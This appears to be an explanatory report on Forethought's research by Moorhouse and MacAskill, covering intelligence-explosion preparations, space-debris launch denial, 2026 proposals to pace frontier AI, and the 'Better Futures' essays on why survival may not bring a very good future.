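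| Form a "union of concerned computer scientists" that won't work for organisations that cross certain lines | Researchers lose this influence once AI does their work |
| Spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries | Extreme concentrations of power are hard to reverse |
| Study rights and minimum design standards for digital minds | Early decisions could affect their welfare for a long time |
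| Limit claims on space resources and require broad consent for missions to other stars | Rules on asteroid mining may come soon and set precedents |

Space governance is the most urgent issue by date. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027, and the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. That is also a reason for caution, since a bad rule could last just as long. Moorhouse had warned against locking in rules too early in his previous guide to space governance. The paper partly addresses this risk by suggesting temporary rules, or rules that apply only once the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's.

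The trigger point is hard to define. The paper's example is AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code merged into its codebase. Whether that amounts to half the labour depends on how much of a researcher's job is writing code.

The paper suggests three ways to slow the explosion. A leading country could build a lead large enough to let it proceed cautiously, governments could require safety tests before release, or developers could start the explosion sooner. Starting sooner could help because improving algorithms now will leave less room for sudden improvement later, which may make the fastest period less extreme. This third option is risky because it gives up time now for a slower peak that may not happen.

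### Moorhouse's study of space debris

In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Moorhouse worked out how much debris it would take to keep rivals from leaving Earth.

He imagined low Earth orbit as a shell with debris spread evenly through it. The expected number of fatal collisions per launch is

*E* = *n* × σ × *v* × *T*

Here *n* is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, *v* is the speed of the fragments relative to the rocket, and *T* is the time the rocket spends in the shell. Its chance of getting through is *e*^(−*E*). From satellite losses, Moorhouse estimated about 10⁻¹¹ fatal hits per square metre per second. A rocket with a cross-section of 100 square metres crosses the shell in about 500 seconds, so *E* is 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one lost rocket in two million launches. Satellites face much more danger because they stay there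 for years.

Debris could also build up by accident through Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which collisions create fragments that cause more collisions. Even with pessimistic assumptions that make space 500,000 times as dangerous, *E* rises only to 0.25. About 78% of rockets would still get through, and each successful launch would cost about 28% more.

Deliberate debris could be much worse. Moorhouse calculated that 6,000 tons of millimetre-sized pellets would cause 10 fatal collisions per launch, so an even chance of getting one rocket through would take about 15,000 launches. With 60,000 tons, there would be 100 collisions per launch, and no realistic number of attempts would be enough.

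These tonnages are too low. By his formula, 100 collisions per launch would take about 580 million kilograms of debris, which is 580,000 tons, not the 58,000 he gives. The two amounts should be about 60,000 and 600,000 tons. Launching even the smaller amount would cost about $60 billion at his price of $1,000 per kilogram, and the whole world put only about 2,000 tons of payload into orbit in 2024. Because more debris is needed, the threat is less serious than he thought, which supports his conclusion.

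His main reason for optimism is shielding. As *E* rises, the number of launches needed grows exponentially, but shielding has to improve only in proportion to *E*. A thin outer sheet can shatter a fast fragment before it reaches the wall behind. He estimated that stopping a fragment about a centimetre across would take a wall 0.66 cm thick with such a sheet and 4.6 cm thick without it. Rocket tanks are already about 0.5 cm thick. He was less sure what would happen if someone designed pellets to get through the shield in one piece.

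Moorhouse concluded that rockets would more likely than not overcome this way of blocking launches, and that the bigger danger was to satellites, including those that detect missile launches and verify arms control agreements. He recommended payload inspections, better tracking of small debris and stricter limits on anti-satellite weapons. A country could still dominate space by growing faster than everyone else, so the larger worry about space remains. He left out other ways to stop launches, such as sabotaging launch sites or shooting rockets down, which he noted could work much better.

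### Calls to slow down in 2026

The paper's forecast assumes no collective slowdown, and by 2026 many people building AI wanted at least the option of one. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less careful rivals.

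The statement is the closest anyone has come to the paper's union of computer scientists, but it still falls far short. The union would have refused to work for organisations that crossed its lines. The statement's signers, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made no such threat.

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and broader pacing of the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases, but rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

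Some of this resembles the paper's proposal for mandatory testing. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, and it has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. None of Amodei's five elements covers digital minds or claims on space.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs but that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His criticism has some merit for audits and risk assessments, which could cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, but less for the waiting period, which mainly holds back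 companies with the most advanced models. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there was still no new law.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the waiting period in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly behind. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably a deal with China.

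Four extra months would help most with work that moves at human speed, such as training officials. They would help much less with new treaties or institutions, which MacAskill and Moorhouse say can take years to negotiate.

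## Why survival may not bring a very good future

Several of the preparations MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, such as rules for dividing up other star systems, are meant to improve the future if humanity survives, and would do little to help it survive. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving this future deserves about as much priority as survival. Moorhouse co-wrote two essays in the series. "No Easy Eutopia" is about how narrow the target of a very good future is, and "Convergence and Compromise" is about whether people might hit it anyway.

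### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, Surviving (*S*) and Flourishing (*F*). Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, for example from extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. Flourishing is how good we should expect the future to be if humanity avoids such a loss, as a share of the best feasible future.

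MacAskill's own views are close to 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which multiply to 8%. Removing every risk to survival would raise the total to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

The comparison depends on the starting numbers. At 95% and 5%, the ratio is 361. But if humanity has a 50% chance of surviving and survivors would achieve 60% of what they could, there is more to gain from survival (30 points against 20). An extra percentage point is always worth more on the lower factor, but equal proportional improvements are worth the same. Raising either factor by 1% of its current value takes MacAskill's total from 8% to 8.08%. Flourishing has more room to improve, but it isn't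 necessarily easier to improve.

MacAskill also argues that people already have selfish reasons to avoid dying in a catastrophe, so the world neglects flourishing more than survival. Another of his arguments, which he credits to Phil Trammell, is that a world that only narrowly escapes catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average. If such worlds would on average reach only 5% of their potential, removing all the risk would gain one point instead of two.

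### How a pleasant future could fall short

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* compares reaching a very good future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The voyage is more likely to succeed if the island is large and near, the ship navigates well, or the crew can send out small boats so that not everyone has to arrive. The essay considers only the island's size and distance. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A eutopia achieves at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" future at least half.

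A future is worth 10% on this scale if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. Many futures that sound wonderful would have to score this low for the argument to work, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive. They also say that taking a gamble on other people's behalf can be wrong even if the gamble is better in this sense.

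Moorhouse and MacAskill begin with the present. People have become rich enough to build a flourishing world, but tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, perhaps enough to cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People with other moral views see other disasters. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and many religious people think most of the world follows the wrong faith. Societies can clearly live with enormous wrongs that few of their members notice. A much richer society would not necessarily keep these wrongs, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that abundance might fix a lot.

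They therefore imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live freely and at peace, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. This future could still miss most of the achievable value. A flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as one flourishing solar system. On some views of population ethics, the ideal is a vast number of moderately good lives, while on others it is far fewer but better lives. If only conscious experience matters, rich lives of friendship and achievement take resources that could have produced pure bliss. But if friendship and achievement matter in themselves, a universe of blissful machines would lack almost everything of value.

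Often no choice is safe on every reasonable view. The residents also might not notice a mistake, because people who never come to exist can't complain, and a society could engineer its descendants to be content with whatever they have.

### Value as a product

One flaw could do this much damage if the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In the essay's example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Raising the one bad score to 0.9 would lift the product to 0.64. Small flaws also compound. Brobin (2026) points out in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* that ten factors of 0.9 multiply to 0.35.

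Moorhouse and MacAskill also try a model that multiplies five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average product is 1/32, or about 0.03. They put the best feasible future at 0.48, which is the 99.9th percentile, but they define it as the 99.99th, which is about 0.64. With that correction, only about 0.6% of futures in the model would be mostly great, fewer than with 0.48.

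The result assumes that the factors are independent. If all five always rose and fell together, the average product would be 1/6, more than five times as high. Some correlation seems likely, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also make good decisions about population and space. In a reply to a reader, finm noted that correlation can greatly improve the expected future without improving the average score on any single factor.

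Multiplying the scores is also an assumption. It fits some cases, such as a person whose life is going well except for severe depression. But if more happiness could make up for less diversity, a single low score would matter much less.

### Fussy and easygoing views

A fussy moral view counts only a narrow range of futures as near-best, while an easygoing view counts many. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough test is to suppose that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. A view is fussy if the chance of a future it counts as mostly great would then be below about 1%.

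Unbounded views set no limit on how good things can get. On the most plausible ones, value grows in proportion to resources. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. About 20 billion galaxies are reachable, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value.

A civilisation would also have to use those galaxies in nearly the best way, because the best uses of resources are probably far better than typical ones. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds nobody has built yet, but even a modest chance that the best uses are enormously better greatly raises their expected value.

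Bounded views seem more forgiving, because a civilisation could come close to the limit without using everything. Most of them turn out fussy anyway.

| What has a limit | How the view combines good and bad | What a mostly-great future needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | In proportion to resources | Nearly all resources, used in nearly the best way |
| The value of the whole universe | Either way | Much the same, since humanity's part is tiny and stays far from the point where extra value counts for less |
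| Humanity's contribution, with a very high limit | Either way | Much the same, since humanity can't get near the limit |
| Humanity's contribution, with a low limit | Scores good and bad separately, then adds the scores | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| Humanity's contribution, with a low limit | Subtracts bad from good, then applies the limit | Much more good than bad (easygoing) |

In the fourth and most surprising case, one star system's worth of good things scores 0.5, halfway to the upper limit of 1, and one star system's worth of bad things scores −0.5. If a civilisation spreads across 10²² stars and all but one of them go perfectly, the good things score almost 1. The one bad system lowers the total to about 0.5, which is enough to put a mostly-great future in doubt.

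Subtracting first avoids this, but has its own odd result. If a future contained a million galaxies of misery and just enough happiness elsewhere to balance them, it would be no better than extinction, yet adding one happy star system would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible, and add that views of this kind may favour extinction if the worst futures are much worse than the best are good.

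The essay concludes that the right view is probably fussy. Four of the five rows are fussy, but that doesn't make fussiness 80% likely. Unbounded views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will find that harder to accept than a puzzle about a million galaxies of misery. The essay also covers only views that can rank every pair of gambles, which it calls a very substantive assumption.

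### Comparing what is at stake

Someone unsure which view is right has to combine them. Moorhouse and MacAskill split their confidence equally between an unbounded view, a view with limits in both directions, and a view with only an upper limit. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on all three. Common-sense utopia then scores 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 respectively, which average about 0.53.

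That method assumes that the same amount is at stake between extinction and the best future on all three views, and nobody has a neutral way to check this. It also makes moral judgements depend on astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the unbounded view's influence on ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd.

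The method can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options:

- The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction.
- The risky option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

On the first method, their figures give the safe option about 0.53 and the risky one about −333, because the worst future has a value of −10,000 on the view with only an upper limit. Another method assumes that suffering is equally bad on this view and the unbounded one. That multiplies the unbounded view's stakes by 10,000, so the risky option scores about 1,667 and the safe one about 167. A third method adjusts the views so that their values vary by the same amount overall, and the safe option scores slightly higher.

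Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer the last two methods, which both give the unbounded view the most influence over choices between good futures. They therefore tentatively conclude that a fair combination is fussy too. The two methods still lead to different choices, so this conclusion only weakly supports any particular decision.

### Aiming for the target, or trading for it

Great futures could still be likely if people aim for them. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. The test for fussiness assumed that people try no harder to reach a great future than they do now. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) drops that assumption.

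Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to hold the right moral view and act on it. People today agree on the value of things like health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. As technology lets people pursue their final goals directly, they may diverge, like walkers who start together in slightly different directions and end up far apart after 100 miles.

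Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual and logical mistakes, but people might still disagree. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people don't want to act on them. If there are none, it's hard to see why people with different starting points would reach the same view. Even two utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are best.

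Greater wealth may not make people much more altruistic, either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. When a reader suggested that richer and wiser people would have more time for ethics, finm partly agreed but said that thinking about ethics would still compete with other leisure activities.

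Trade is the more promising route. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they want. Groups could also share projects, such as creating beings that are both blissful and wise.

But trade works badly between groups that each want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes. It therefore helps least on the unbounded views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think should have the most influence. Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does. If bad things weigh heavily, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. And if only a few people hold power, there may be nobody with the right view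 among those bargaining.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill had put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it could be. Some of these arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after studying them further he settled on 5–10%. So although the essays sound pessimistic, he had become several times more optimistic about flourishing since 2022. The 5–10% figure is his overall judgement, and no model in the essays produces it.

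### Whether the outcome is already settled

An estimated 10% chance of a great future could mean that people's choices will decide the outcome, or that humanity is probably doomed to a poor future whatever anyone does, with a small chance that a great one is practically guaranteed. Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato examined this difference in *Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, which Forethought published in January 2026.

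An illustration, which is not their model, shows why it matters. Suppose some effort improves the odds of a great future by a tenth. If the chance is definitely 10%, the effort adds about 0.9 percentage points. Suppose instead there is a 90% probability that the chance is 1%, and a 10% probability that it is 91%. The average is still 10%, but the same effort adds less than 0.2 points on average, because it does little when the outcome is nearly certain.

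With their own numbers, this uncertainty made work on flourishing look about half as promising as before, which they considered meaningful but not decisive. They also drew two rules of thumb. The first is that when several factors multiply, you should act as if you are optimistic about the ones you aren't working on. The second is to choose problems whose difficulty you are less uncertain about, other things equal.

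### Objections and replies

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that it is less clear what work on flourishing can achieve. This is why he puts flourishing in the same range of priority as survival, not above it. On his numbers, a percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight of Surviving, so work on flourishing could gain one-eighth as many points and still do as much good. After the halving, it would need to gain about a quarter as many. These margins are small when the effects are so hard to measure. He still thinks people can do concrete things today, and the areas he finds promising include preventing concentration of power, giving AI good values as well as obedience, and improving decisions about space and digital beings.

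jackva, a forum user, objected to a week of public debate on this sort of comparison, because few projects clearly help one factor and not the other. That is a fair point about concentration of power, which could bring on a catastrophe or spoil a future without one. The comparison is more useful for choosing between, say, pandemic defences and research on the rights of digital minds.

In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited forum users to question Moorhouse about the series that April. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader compared society to a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. The reader suggested that if the ship will probably miss the island, people could improve the ship and look for good waters nearby.

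Moorhouse agreed that the island picture was misleading in some ways, since life on board matters too and the value of the voyage may depend on the route. He was also sympathetic to the worry that chasing the best future could justify reckless plans, such as centralising power and hoping that whoever holds it chooses well. He saw great futures as a useful guide to which actions do the most good on average, and hoped that aiming for them would usually involve much the same actions as making modest improvements. The reader answered that the two aims can conflict, because the nearest improvement can lie in the opposite direction from the best future, a problem the philosopher Gerald Gaus had described.

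People also disagree about how human the future should be. Moorhouse described a "humanity forever" view, which holds that a future run by AI successors could contain nothing we care about, even if they reflected carefully and did nothing we would find offensive. Others think a great future has to be radically different from the present. He thought the two sides might be able to trade. He also accepted that someone could reasonably expect a great future, for example if they cared mainly about their own part of it and trusted that nothing repugnant would happen in the rest. He thought the essays made such positions harder to hold, but not "totally doomed".

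Moorhouse conceded that there is a "missing mood" in measuring futures as fractions of the best. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the maximum could still be far better than today's world, and all its joy and freedom would be real, even though the fraction makes it sound barren. The numbers are only for comparing options. He also said that the series leaves out futures worse than extinction to keep its argument focused, not because they are very unlikely.

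In the same thread, he said that longtermism rarely decides which topics he would prioritise at Forethought, because most of them could matter enormously within our lifetimes. That is a good reason to work on them even for someone who doubts we can influence the distant future. But their near-term importance can't support the 36-fold comparison, which depends largely on how much better the best distant futures could be.

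### Moorhouse's earlier comment on survival

Moorhouse had written about survival and moral wrongs before, in a forum reply to a biology student who planned to work on preventing pandemics. The student feared that humanity would keep torturing animals at a growing scale, and asked whether people should then try to make extinction more likely. Moorhouse's forum profile still listed Longview as his current job, so he probably replied before joining Forethought.

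He agreed that we only partly know whether the future will be good. But he argued that if humanity survives and keeps committing moral crimes, people will still be around to notice, and they will know more about how to stop those crimes and whether the attempt is likely to succeed. He thought learning this was reason enough to stay alive.

Another user doubted that efforts to end factory farming would become more likely to succeed, or that better information could justify the suffering of trillions of animals in the meantime. Moorhouse said both points made sense and that he was also pessimistic about roughly the next 25 years. In the longer run, he hoped for cheaper and better meat substitutes and a change in ethics. He also said that wild animals would still suffer if humans were gone, and that there were surely ways to end factory farming without "the worst calamity ever".

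"No Easy Eutopia" does not reverse this, because the comment compared survival with extinction, while the essay compares an ordinary surviving future with a much better one, and people have to survive to reach either. Moorhouse was already unsure that the future would be good. But the essays weaken one step of his earlier argument by giving reasons why survivors might not notice their moral crimes or care enough to stop them. For example, chickens can't protest against how they are treated, and people could design digital minds that never complain.
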